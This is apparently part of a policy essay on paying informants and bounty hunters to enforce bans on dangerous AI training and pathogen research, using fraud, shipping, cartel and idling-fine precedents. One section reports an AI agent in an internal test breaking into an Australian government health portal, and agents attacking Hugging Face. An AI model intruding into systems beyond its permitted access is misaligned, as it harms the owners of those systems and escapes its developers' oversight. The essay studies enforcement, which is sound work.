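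Later publications develop or summarise the same theory. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) present the private regulators as auditors and still recommend vigilant incentives. *A Tale of Two Regulatory Markets* briefly summarises the 2023 results. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* uses a separate model of policing and finds that theft is lowest with the right balance between rewards for success and penalties for weak enforcement. This gives some support to combining payments with penalties for missed violations, but the finding also comes only from a model.

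The case against bounties in *Both Eyes Open* depends on companies being able to see how closely a regulator is watching them. That assumption is plausible for an auditor who visits the office and asks for test results, but less so for an engineer who might report her employer. The company can't easily tell whether she would report it, and she can notice an illegal training run at work without investing in detection. A reward for her could go unclaimed for years without putting anyone out of business, so the rarity of violations is a stronger objection to professional bounty hunters than to rewards for insiders.

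## Must the violation be hard for the state to detect?

A reward buys information, so its value depends on who already knows about the violation. Anyone may be able to see it, insiders may know while the state doesn't, or only the offender may know.

### Adding witnesses to the deterrence sum

We can split the detection probability *p* into two parts. Let *s* be the chance that the state finds the violation on its own, *k* the chance that somebody other than the offender knows enough to prove it, and *r* the chance that such a person reports it. Then

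*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *k* × *r*.

A reward mainly raises *r*, which matters only when the state has missed the violation and somebody else can prove it. The table below assumes a reward raises *r* from 10 to 50 percent and the fine is $10 million. These figures and the values of *s* and *k* are invented.

| Who knows | *s* | *k* | *p* without a reward | *p* with a reward | Rise in expected penalty |
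|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 90% | 100% | 91% | 95% | $400,000 |
| Insiders but not the state | 5% | 90% | 14% | 48% | $3.4 million |
| Almost nobody but the offender | 5% | 2% | 5% | 6% | $76,000 |

A violation has to be secret for information about it to be worth buying, but private enforcement can be useful even when the violation is public. If a company announces a forbidden AI model on its website, the agency can read the announcement without paying an informant. If the agency still does nothing, it lacks money or political support, and an informant reward can't supply either. A qui tam suit might help, because the private plaintiff can continue without the agency.

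When only the offender knows about the violation, there is almost nobody to pay for reporting it. Even if every witness in the bottom row came forward, *p* would rise only to about 7 percent. A reward for confessing could still work, but it would have the problems that Hanson and Extinction Bounties disagree about.

Offenders can respond to a reward by telling fewer people, which lowers *k* and weakens the bounty. But a project that hides the violation from most of its staff will probably move more slowly.

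### Three secret projects

A covert training run inside a company most resembles the middle row. People have to buy or rent the chips, keep them running and prepare the data, but not all of them could prove a violation. A data-centre technician might see thousands of chips working for weeks without knowing whether the company was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Suppose ten people understand the run well enough to prove it, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. If a reward raises each person's chance to 20 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 89 percent. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because colleagues share loyalties and fears and may all stay silent for the same reason.

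An undeclared pathogen experiment could involve fewer people. The technician in the influenza example saw the real protocol, but a more careful scientist might give her only routine tasks, such as growing cells, and tell just one colleague the purpose. With two potential informants, the same reward raises the chance of a report from about 10 percent to 36 percent. Publishing the experiment would make it much easier to detect, but only after it had been done.

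A person working alone has no colleague who might report him. Extinction Bounties accepts that someone could in theory build a superhuman AI in isolation, but considers it unlikely in a world where nobody can make even a pencil alone. This is a good reason to expect that he would need suppliers, but they don't need to know what their goods will be used for. A scientist who already has a laboratory and a virus sample may need very little from anyone else. In such cases, controls on dangerous materials would probably do more than a bounty.

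### Who uncovers corporate fraud?

The evidence about hidden fraud is better than the evidence about hidden research. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) looked at shareholder lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They removed suits that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million, along with several other kinds of doubtful case, which left 216 alleged frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom.

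They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. This was sometimes not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

The companies' own managers or boards revealed 64 of the frauds. The other 152 came to light as follows:

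| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| The media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11.2% |

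The agency that polices securities fraud found only about one case in fifteen. Employees found only about one in six, so insiders were far from the only useful source. Analysts and short sellers could start from published accounts and share prices. An unlicensed experiment or training run may produce nothing similar for outsiders to study, so insiders might matter more for detecting those violations.

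Health care provided a rough test of bounties. The government pays many American medical bills, so employees who discover fraud in the industry can often bring a qui tam suit. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds (41 percent) and 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 percent). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p-value = 0.005).

Dyck and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. Employees in regulated industries might take wrongdoing more seriously, or health-care companies might have fewer layers of management, so more staff would see what executives do. The gap remained when they controlled for both. They also checked whether the chance of a reward had encouraged weak cases. In health care, 13 of 30 suits (43 percent) ended in dismissal or a small settlement, compared with 272 of 471 (58 percent) in other industries. The paper prints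 36.7 percent for health care, which doesn't match its counts, but either figure is lower than in other industries.

Seventeen cases is a small sample. If employees had revealed two fewer of them, their share would have been 29 percent. Some employees had motives other than a reward. A vice president at HealthSouth, a hospital company, filed no qui tam suit and received a 27-month prison sentence for his part in the fraud. The sample also leaves out every fraud that stayed secret, so we can't use it to estimate how many offenders kept their fraud secret.

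Still, the reward seems a plausible explanation, because speaking up otherwise did employees more harm than good. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had to accept very different duties. The three successful qui tam relators whose cases had settled collected an average of $46.7 million. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees confidential reporting channels and protection from dismissal, but no bounty. The employees' share of detections then fell from 18 to 13 percent, although the later figure is based on only five cases.

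Qui tam suits also tend to come from insiders. Aaron Kesselheim and David Studdert found that 75 percent of whistleblowers in health-care fraud cases worked for the defendant, according to Health Imaging's *Whistleblowers helped DoJ collect nearly $10B in healthcare fraud cases*. Whistleblowers started about 90 percent of the Justice Department's health-care fraud cases, according to KFF Health News' *Whistle-Blower Lawsuits Helped Recover At Least $9.3B From Health Care Providers*. Anyone with the evidence can bring a qui tam suit, so the high proportion of employees suggests that most other people lack the necessary inside knowledge. Beri and Baker found an even higher proportion of insiders in their 30 cases, though most of these were famous.

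### Rewards for ship crews

The closest working precedent for paying people to expose a hidden, dangerous activity comes from shipping. Oily water collects in the bottom of a ship, and the crew must pass it through a separator before pumping it into the sea. They must also record what they do with it in an Oil Record Book. Some engineers bypass the separator with a hose or improvised pipe, known as a magic pipe, and pump the oily water straight overboard. The coastguard can't watch the whole ocean, but engine-room crew may see the pipe.

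The American law against this is the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, which implements the international MARPOL treaty. A knowing violation is a felony. The judge may choose to reward an informant with up to half of the fine if the information leads to a conviction, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *What is the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships?*.

In 2011 a Coast Guard team inspected the cargo ship *Aquarosa* in Baltimore and noticed nothing wrong. Then a crew member, Salvador Lopez, handed the lead inspector a note saying he had a secret to share, according to an account republished by the Society of Environmental Journalists. The investigation began with a phone containing 300 pictures of a magic pipe discharging sludge and oily waste, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Illegal ocean dumping persists despite DOJ crackdown*. Even aboard the ship, the inspectors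 needed someone to tell them what had happened at sea.

Crews have also brought other kinds of evidence. One sailor who objected to dumping near the New England coast kept a journal hidden inside another book. In Tampa in 2014, crew members of the gas carrier *Marigola* showed inspectors a video of a magic pipe in place. A court later ordered the owner, Carbofin, to pay $2.75 million, according to gCaptain's *Recent APPS Case Shows Importance of Whistleblowers* (2015).

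Prosecutors can also rely on the ship's paperwork. The crew of the *Protefs* dumped oily water between April and June 2020 and didn't record the dumping in the Oil Record Book. The company managing the ship pleaded guilty to two felonies and received a $2 million fine and four years' probation, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)*. Prosecutors can compare a false log with a sailor's photographs even after the oil is gone.

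The rewards are large for most sailors but much smaller than those in the big qui tam cases. According to slides by a whistleblowers' lawyer, published by the Environmental Law Institute (2019), 205 people shared about $33 million from the 100 most recent prosecutions, an average of about $161,000 each. The largest individual reward was $2.1 million. In the Overseas Shipholding case of 2007, twelve crew members received $437,500 each, for a total of $5.25 million, or about 14 percent of the $37 million the company had to pay.

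More than half of prosecutions over oily-water separators began with a whistleblower, according to Justice Department figures in Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012). This is good evidence that the rewards, or at least reports from crews, produce cases. The figures don't measure what share of illegal dumping the authorities catch, or how many of these sailors would have come forward without a reward.

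Maritime Professional also raises the main criticism of the scheme. International safety rules require shipping companies to name a contact on land to whom crews can report problems. Critics say that some sailors instead gather evidence for months while the ship goes on polluting, and wait to report it until they reach an American port, where they can earn a reward.

Judges have discretion over the reward, so they can pay less to someone who waited. But this also means that a sailor can't be sure of getting anything, even if he reports immediately. If someone waited to report an illegal training run, the developer could have time to finish the forbidden model.

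### What OpenAI knew and what Australia knew

The ship scheme depends on insiders noticing the violation. In 2026 an AI agent made by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI itself apparently didn't notice for almost two months.

During an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read some internal files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Documents released in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, give the following dates in Australian time:

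| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |

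OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and said an investigation would also cover why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Part of the evidence had been on the government's server since June.

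OpenAI found the breach while reviewing its agents' past activity. It began the review after they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. No bounty could have helped before somebody at OpenAI read the relevant logs. A reward might have led an employee to contact the government between 12 August and 10 September, but even a report on 12 August would have saved only 29 of the 83 days. OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

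It is also unclear whether there would have been a penalty, and without one, an employee promised 30 percent of it would have received nothing. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and the deputy prime minister said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. But Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the agent as having broken no current law, and reports that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

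The breach did little damage, and Albanese himself called it minor. But it adds a fourth possibility to the three in the table, that nobody knows about the violation, including the offender. Paying people to report can't fix this. Either the developer or somebody else has to monitor the developer's systems.

### Could compulsory reports, audits or chip tracking do the same job?

A government could require developers to report incidents themselves. After the Medicare breach, Australia accepted 18 recommendations from an official review. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information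 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

If the law had required OpenAI to report within three days of discovery, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That is almost as much time as a bounty could have saved, and the government wouldn't have had to pay anyone. But the deadline wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before discovery unless the law also required developers to check their agents' activity promptly.

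Compulsory reports work best for accidents that a company is willing to admit, since a developer that deliberately hides a training run won't report it. But a duty to report can make a bounty easier to earn, just as the Oil Record Book helps ship crews. An engineer may struggle to prove that a training run was dangerous, but she could more easily show that her employer knew about it in August and filed no report. So reporting rules and rewards seem to work better together, provided the law penalizes companies for not reporting.

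Audits could find violations that nobody reports, but auditors need both access and a reason to disclose what they find. Financial auditors have good access, yet they revealed only 16 of the 152 frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample. In half of those 16 cases, the auditor lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15 percent of cases in which another outsider exposed the fraud.

After the reforms of 2002, the auditors' share of detections rose from 6 to 24 percent. The reforms had independent directors choose the auditor instead of managers, and banned audit firms from selling consulting services to companies they audited. Auditors also faced a greater risk of liability after Enron. Dyck and colleagues can't say which change mattered most, but the rise suggests that better rules for auditors can achieve a lot without bounties. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute, a government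 body, assess AI models, which would avoid having auditors who depend on their clients for work.

An auditor mostly sees what the developer shows him. The developer could present its declared models for testing and leave out a secret one in a rented data centre, but an informant could tell the auditor which data centre to visit.

Governments could also track the chips used to train AI models. A register of large purchases would show who has enough computing power for an illegal run, which would raise *s*, the chance that the state finds such a run unaided. If *s* rose from 5 to 60 percent in the middle row of the first table, the reward would add 14 percentage points to the detection probability instead of 34. The reward would still be useful, but less than half as useful as before.

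Insiders might fill gaps in chip tracking. Beri and Baker note that smugglers have taken AI chips into China despite American export controls, and suggest that whistleblowers could help expose them. Even an accurate register would show only where the chips are. A company could legally own a large cluster, use it to serve customers during the day and train a forbidden model at night. To detect that, the state would have to monitor what the chips compute or hear from someone who works there.

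Pathogens are harder to track than chips, because a laboratory can grow more virus from a small sample, often with equipment it also uses for harmless work. Inspectors could check declared stocks and protocols, but a false protocol might look normal. Rewarding laboratory staff who report violations could therefore add more to inspections in biology than in AI, as long as the scientist running the experiment has told at least one of them what it is for.

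## Does it help that few people can do the research?

Very few people can advance AI at the frontier. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* estimates that its scheme would affect only a few thousand top researchers worldwide. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. The count ranges from thousands, if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company.

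How well a bounty works depends less on the total number of researchers than on how they are spread across organisations. Five companies with 1,000 researchers each employ as many researchers as 1,000 laboratories with five each. The five companies are much easier to inspect, and they would also find it harder to keep a secret because more people could report it.

### Few organisations are easier for everyone to watch

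Private enforcers and public agencies both benefit from having few organisations to watch. A bounty hunter with only five possible targets can study each one's suppliers and get to know its former staff, and an insurer with few clients can send an engineer to visit them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests placing full-time auditors in the AI companies most likely to break a research ban. If each organisation needed four auditors, five companies would need 20 and 1,000 laboratories would need 4,000.

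A concentrated industry makes bounties cheaper to run but less necessary. It can also make insiders less willing to report. If an engineer reports one of only five companies that employ people with her skills, the other four may refuse to hire her.

Inspectors can work inside OpenAI's offices, but they can't monitor a laboratory they don't know about. Besides established companies, Scher worries about covert state projects and academics who might continue the research for ideological reasons. A reward could help more in these last two cases, if someone inside is willing to talk.

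How many organisations could break the law also depends on what it forbids. A frontier training run needs a huge number of chips, but many of the experiments that lead to better algorithms don't. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Researchers still need larger experiments, which are easier to detect, to learn which ideas keep working at scale. A ban on the largest training runs might therefore affect a handful of companies, while a ban on the research behind them could affect many university departments.

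### How likely is it that somebody talks?

Extinction Bounties argues that large groups would be "virtually doomed" under its scheme, because even a small chance of betrayal per person adds up quickly. The earlier calculation for ten colleagues works for a group of any size. If *n* people know about an illegal project and each independently reports it with probability *q*, the chance of at least one report is

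1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each of 100 people has a 1 percent chance of reporting, the probability that everyone stays silent is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, so the chance of at least one report is 63 percent. If each person's chance is 3 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 95 percent.

| People who know | 1% chance each | 3% chance each | 20% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 67% |
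| 10 | 10% | 26% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If a reward raises each person's chance of reporting the research from 1 to 3 percent, the chance that at least one person reports it rises by 32 percentage points in a group of 100 but only 9 in a group of five. In a group of 300, it rises by only about 5 points, because someone would probably have reported the research anyway.

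Frontier AI projects have been large enough for this to matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. The lists are a rough guide to how many people could report, because they leave out staff such as data-centre workers who might notice something, and some of the people named may have known only their own part of the project. The paper suggests letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told inspectors, which would help an engineer recognise a false declaration.

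*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same formula to model leaks from supposed scientific conspiracies. But the formula overestimates the chance of a leak if colleagues follow one another instead of deciding independently. If the 100 people belong to ten teams, and each team acts as one with a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of a report falls from 63 to about 10 percent.

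A shared workplace culture can have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the staff are so loyal that nobody would report, and a 50 percent chance that each of them would have a 2 percent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 percent per person, but the chance of a report from 100 people is only 43 percent. Adding more employees could never raise it above 50 percent.

### Is 1 percent realistic?

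Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated leak rates from three scandals: the internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic science. For each, Grimes calculated the rate that would have given a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time the scandal came out. The rates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. Even at the highest rate, a secret kept by 100 people would have only a 2.4 percent chance of leaking in a year.

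These rates are deliberately low. Grimes counted all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency as conspirators, although far fewer would have known about the surveillance, and counted about 500 people at the FBI. If we count only the 28 FBI hair analysts at the centre of the forensic scandal, the same method gives a leak rate of about 0.4 percent per person per year. At that rate, a group of 100 would have roughly a one-in-three chance of a leak each year.

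On the other hand, Grimes could use only conspiracies that somebody had exposed, which may make the rates too high. Extinction Bounties has a similar problem when it treats the SEC's large awards as proof that even the best-hidden conspiracies reliably leak. The SEC pays nothing for a conspiracy that nobody reports, so its awards can't show how many stay secret.

A large bounty should raise the rate, but we can't tell from these scandals by how much, so the 1 percent and 3 percent in the table are better read as illustrations than as forecasts.

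### Offenders can keep the group small

Grimes thinks lasting conspiracies probably stay secret because they have few members, rather than because their members are unusually loyal. At the lowest leak rate, a group could have up to 2,531 members with a less than 5 percent chance of exposure over five years. At the highest rate, the limit would be about 42 members.

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical paper on Britain's National Health Service, models a conspiracy that needs a certain number of members to succeed. The conspirators recruit exactly that number, because each extra member adds risk without making success more likely. The minimum might be dozens of engineers for an illegal training run, or one scientist and an assistant for a pathogen experiment.

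If the research takes at least five people, a bounty needs a large effect on each member's willingness to report. Even if it raises each member's chance of reporting to 20 percent, the project still has a one-in-three chance of staying secret.

AI may also reduce the minimum number of people needed for AI research. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time any international ban takes effect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that this would leave fewer potential informants, although companies might still need people to lead them and maintain their data centres. The paper also raises the possibility of training the AI systems to refuse illegal work and report it. A developer could remove that training, but the employees who removed it would then know about the violation.

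### What can we learn from cartels?

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree not to compete, for example by fixing prices. Competition authorities often offer leniency to a member that confesses and provides evidence against the others. Cartels are a useful comparison for AI because a few companies may take part in dangerous research, and each has something to gain from betraying the rest.

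Suppose two companies share an illegal training run. Each expects to gain $20 million and has a 20 percent chance of paying a $50 million fine, so each expects a net gain of $10 million if both stay silent. If one confesses, the other loses the project and pays the fine. Let *c* be the chance that the other company confesses. The expected value of staying silent, in millions of dollars, is

(1 − *c*) × 10 − *c* × 50 = 10 − 60*c*.

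Without leniency, confessing means paying $50 million, so it is never better than staying silent. If the first company to confess pays nothing, confessing becomes worthwhile for a company that believes *c* is above about 17 percent. Adding a $5 million reward lowers that threshold to about 8 percent. Leniency therefore depends on distrust between the members, and a reward lets it work with less distrust.

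This is theory and doesn't measure how many cartels such programmes have broken up. Counting confessions wouldn't settle that either, because it leaves out the cartels that survived. The comparison with cartels is also limited, because a developer that runs an illegal project alone has no partner who could report it.

But governments can offer leniency to employees as well as companies. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* assumes that exposure is worse for someone who hid something with others than for someone who acted alone. People who have already joined therefore have a reason to keep quiet, but in the model an amnesty makes them more likely to disclose, as leniency does for cartel members. This could matter in practice, since Beri and Baker found that 20 to 33 percent of the whistleblowers they studied were complicit in the wrongdoing. If a bounty excluded everyone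 who had worked on an illegal training run, most of the people able to prove it happened could not claim the bounty.

### New York pays people to report thousands of trucks

Private enforcement can work even when there are many offenders. New York City forbids most vehicles from idling for more than three minutes, or for more than one minute near schools and parks. Since 2018 it has rewarded residents who send in a timestamped video of a truck or bus breaking the rule. According to Land Line's *NYC’s anti-idling ‘bounty hunter’ program challenged in federal court* (2026), a resident gets 25 percent of the fine, which is usually $350, so a typical video earns $87.50. One man has reportedly made nearly $1 million since 2019.

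Residents now do almost all the detection. Their programme accounted for 99.7 percent of the city's idling tickets in 2023, and in 2024 it led to more than 118,000 summonses, according to advocates' data in Streetsblog NYC's *Amazon Owes Nearly $10M Unpaid Fines for Idling in New York City* (2026).

Idling is easy to prove because anyone on the pavement can film it and a truck's number plate leads to its owner. There are many offenders, but being able to identify them seems to matter more than their number. A bounty hunter looking for secret research, by contrast, may not know which building to watch.

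Having many offenders causes more trouble after someone has reported them. Meyer (2026), in *Watchdog*, describes an analysis by the campaign group Reinvent Albany, which found that 19 percent of the 13,837 hearings scheduled between 29 June and 29 July 2026 had already moved from an earlier date. A case typically takes at least 15 months to reach a hearing. The tribunal finds a violation 90 percent of the time, but companies can postpone hearings without giving a reason, and some don't pay when they lose. One shuttle-bus company had paid only two of the 84 violations that the tribunal upheld. In response, the tribunal says it applies the same rules to everyone and handles about a million summonses a year.

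In March 2026, Amazon owed New York City $9.8 million for 5,268 idling violations. In May the city announced that it had recovered more than $9 million (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines*, 2026). So the city can collect large debts, but residents who depend on a share of the fine may have to wait a long time.

A ban on dangerous research would probably produce far fewer cases, so a court could give each one more attention. But the defendants might have much more money to spend on delay.

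The idling programme has also met opposition. The American Bus Association has sued the city, complaining that private companies pay fines while vehicles owned by the city and state escape them. Guthrie (2026) reports in *TANY leads lawsuit against New York City's idling law* that a trucking association has brought its own suit. Two members of Congress have proposed banning the payments and letting buses anywhere in the country idle for 15 minutes, according to Streetsblog NYC's *'Pay-to'Play' Jersey Rep. Josh Gottheimer Wants to Kill Citizen Idling Enforcement* (2026). One City Council bill would raise the maximum fines, while another would cut the rewards and add exemptions. The council postponed a June hearing on both until October.

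If bus companies can organise this much opposition to a $350 fine, a few large AI companies could presumably organise more against a $50 million fine. A small group of companies is easier to watch, but it can also lobby together more easily.

### Can the law reach the researchers?

A bounty is much weaker if the developer can move to a country without one. If the same work is legal abroad, the law stops the developer only when the gain from the work is smaller than both the cost of moving, *m*, and the expected penalty, *p* × *f*.

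Suppose the fine is $50 million and the chance of conviction is 50 percent, so the expected penalty is $25 million. If moving to another country costs $8 million, a developer that expects to gain $15 million from the research will move. Doubling the bounty at home wouldn't change that. The government would have to make moving harder, or persuade the other country to adopt a similar ban.

Extinction Bounties warns that some countries might welcome risky projects for economic or strategic reasons. It favours a global treaty under which governments would jointly define the forbidden AI work and enforce the ban with fine-insured bounties. Failing that, it suggests a coalition that might include the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. China is a large omission because it is home to DeepSeek, one of the companies whose compliance Scher thinks a ban would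 need to verify.

The last option in *Extinction Bounties* is for one powerful country to act alone. The United States could fine people for forbidden work done anywhere in the world if they operate in the United States or do business with its citizens, and pay whoever reports them. American law against foreign bribery already reaches some conduct abroad. An earlier essay, *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, suggests that high enough bounties could lead people to bring outsiders into the state that pays the bounties. A legislature would need to rule out paying people who do this by kidnapping.

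Enforcement against a foreign developer would also require assets that American courts could seize. If the developer owes $50 million but has only $5 million within their reach, an informant entitled to 30 percent of the money collected would get at most $1.5 million. Compulsory insurance would help only if the developer wanted to operate in the United States and had to buy cover there.

Extinction Bounties considers it very unlikely that acting alone would lead to armed conflict, partly because the policy would affect only a few thousand researchers. That small number isn't very reassuring, because a government might care a great deal about even a few hundred of them if they were working on its most important military project.

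### What if the offender is a government?

A state running its own secret project wouldn't buy insurance against fines, and its courts would be unlikely to convict it. Other governments would have to fund a bounty themselves and protect an informant whose own government might treat her report as treason.

Proposals for verifying international AI agreements therefore offer informants more than money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and giving them reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. It rates such a programme as highly feasible within a year. Scher would add financial rewards modelled on the SEC's and extend asylum to the informant's family. Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States can grant to foreign informants.

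*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would protect whistleblowers who report unmonitored training runs, hidden chip clusters, chips diverted to secret facilities or prohibited research. According to the notes, people working on such projects may come forward because they fear superintelligence themselves. If so, a safe way out of the country could matter more to them than a bounty.

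Whistleblower programmes depend partly on the suspected state's cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for employers to prevent reporting. A government could allow these meetings at its declared laboratories and use a small, carefully vetted team at undeclared ones. The paper calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear for this reason, and treats them as one layer of verification alongside intelligence gathering and technical checks on chips.

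Someone must also be able to investigate an informant's report. Scher proposes international search warrants and points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a member can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice. No member has ever used that right, so a treaty could give inspectors strong powers that are never used, leaving the informant's evidence unchecked.

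Even a secretive government may need help from people outside its vetted team. For example, it might build a data centre under water to hide it from satellites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that few companies have experience with this. The government might have to hire one of those companies, whose engineers could then report the project.

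## How precisely must the law define the forbidden research?

Someone who reports a secret project gets paid only if the project turns out to be illegal, so informants, bounty hunters and laboratories all need to know what the law forbids.

### Why a loose rule is worse with paid enforcers

Suppose legislators want to stop experiments that could start a pandemic, so the influenza statute forbids "any change that helps an influenza virus spread". Those words arguably also cover vaccine manufacturers, who routinely select viruses that grow well in hens' eggs. Landes and Posner think rules overreach like this because lawmakers can't foresee every case and language is ambiguous. Describing the forbidden acts in more detail would open loopholes.

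A public agency can choose not to enforce a law against harmless breaches. Police ignore minor traffic offences, and building inspectors overlook breaches of codes that would prevent new construction if enforced. Landes and Posner admit that agencies sometimes choose their cases capriciously, but the legislature can check on them each year when they request funding.

Nobody checks on bounty hunters in this way. In Landes and Posner's model, hunters pursue harmful and harmless breaches equally if the fine and the cost of a conviction are the same for both. With dangerous research, they might even prefer the harmless ones. A vaccine company keeps honest records, so proving its breach might cost $200,000, while exposing a secret laboratory might cost $3 million. A hunter who keeps the whole $10 million fine would make $9.8 million from the vaccine company and $7 million from the secret laboratory.

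Becker and Stigler's rule that a losing hunter pays the defendant's legal expenses wouldn't help. It discourages weak cases, but this hunter would win, because the company broke the law as written. Landes and Posner say this already happens in American antitrust law, where private plaintiffs sometimes win large sums in cases that have little to do with the law's purpose.

The legislature could redraft the statute to exempt vaccine work, but careful drafting is expensive, and a laboratory could abuse the exemption by recording an illegal experiment as vaccine work.

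Courts could instead refuse to convict the vaccine company. Juries have often acquitted people charged under laws they disliked. But the company would still have to go through a trial without being sure of the result. Hanson also suggests that his scheme might do without juries, which would remove one check on such convictions.

Landes and Posner's other option is to let private enforcers sue only after an agency has interpreted the statute. This seems the best of the three for technical research, because the agency can employ virologists and a legislature mostly can't. The drawback is delay, as a new American standard for companies that make DNA to order illustrates. From 13 October 2026, these companies must look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, rather than because they resemble something on a government list. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has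 No Clear Playbook* that the government had promised guidance before the deadline but still hadn't issued it on 2 October.

Landes and Posner point out that the last two options only move discretion from one official body to another. If we trust courts to throw out unreasonable cases, we could also trust them to throw out an agency's discriminatory ones, which weakens the argument for replacing the agency.

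An informant reward avoids most of this problem because an agency still decides whether to bring the case. A qui tam suit gives less protection because the relator can proceed without the government. The law must define the forbidden research most precisely when it relies on bounty hunters or private rights to sue.

### Compute thresholds

A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, lets a court establish a breach from a measurable fact, whereas a ban on dangerous driving requires the court to weigh the circumstances.

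The closest thing to a speed limit in AI law is a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union, California and New York all have one. Developers who cross it must assess risks or disclose information, but the laws don't forbid the training.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | A presumption that the model poses "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
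| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Public reports on new models and reports of serious safety incidents, with further duties for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report by the time the developer releases a new or substantially changed model, with further duties for large developers |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's duties apply to developers that make their models available in the state. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model are exempt.

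An insider with the right records could work out whether a training run had crossed 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of capacity. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach the threshold after about 145 days. At 35 percent of capacity, they would need about 165 days. If the two sides disagreed about which percentage was right, they could dispute whether a 150-day run had crossed the threshold, but a 300-day run would have crossed it at either rate.

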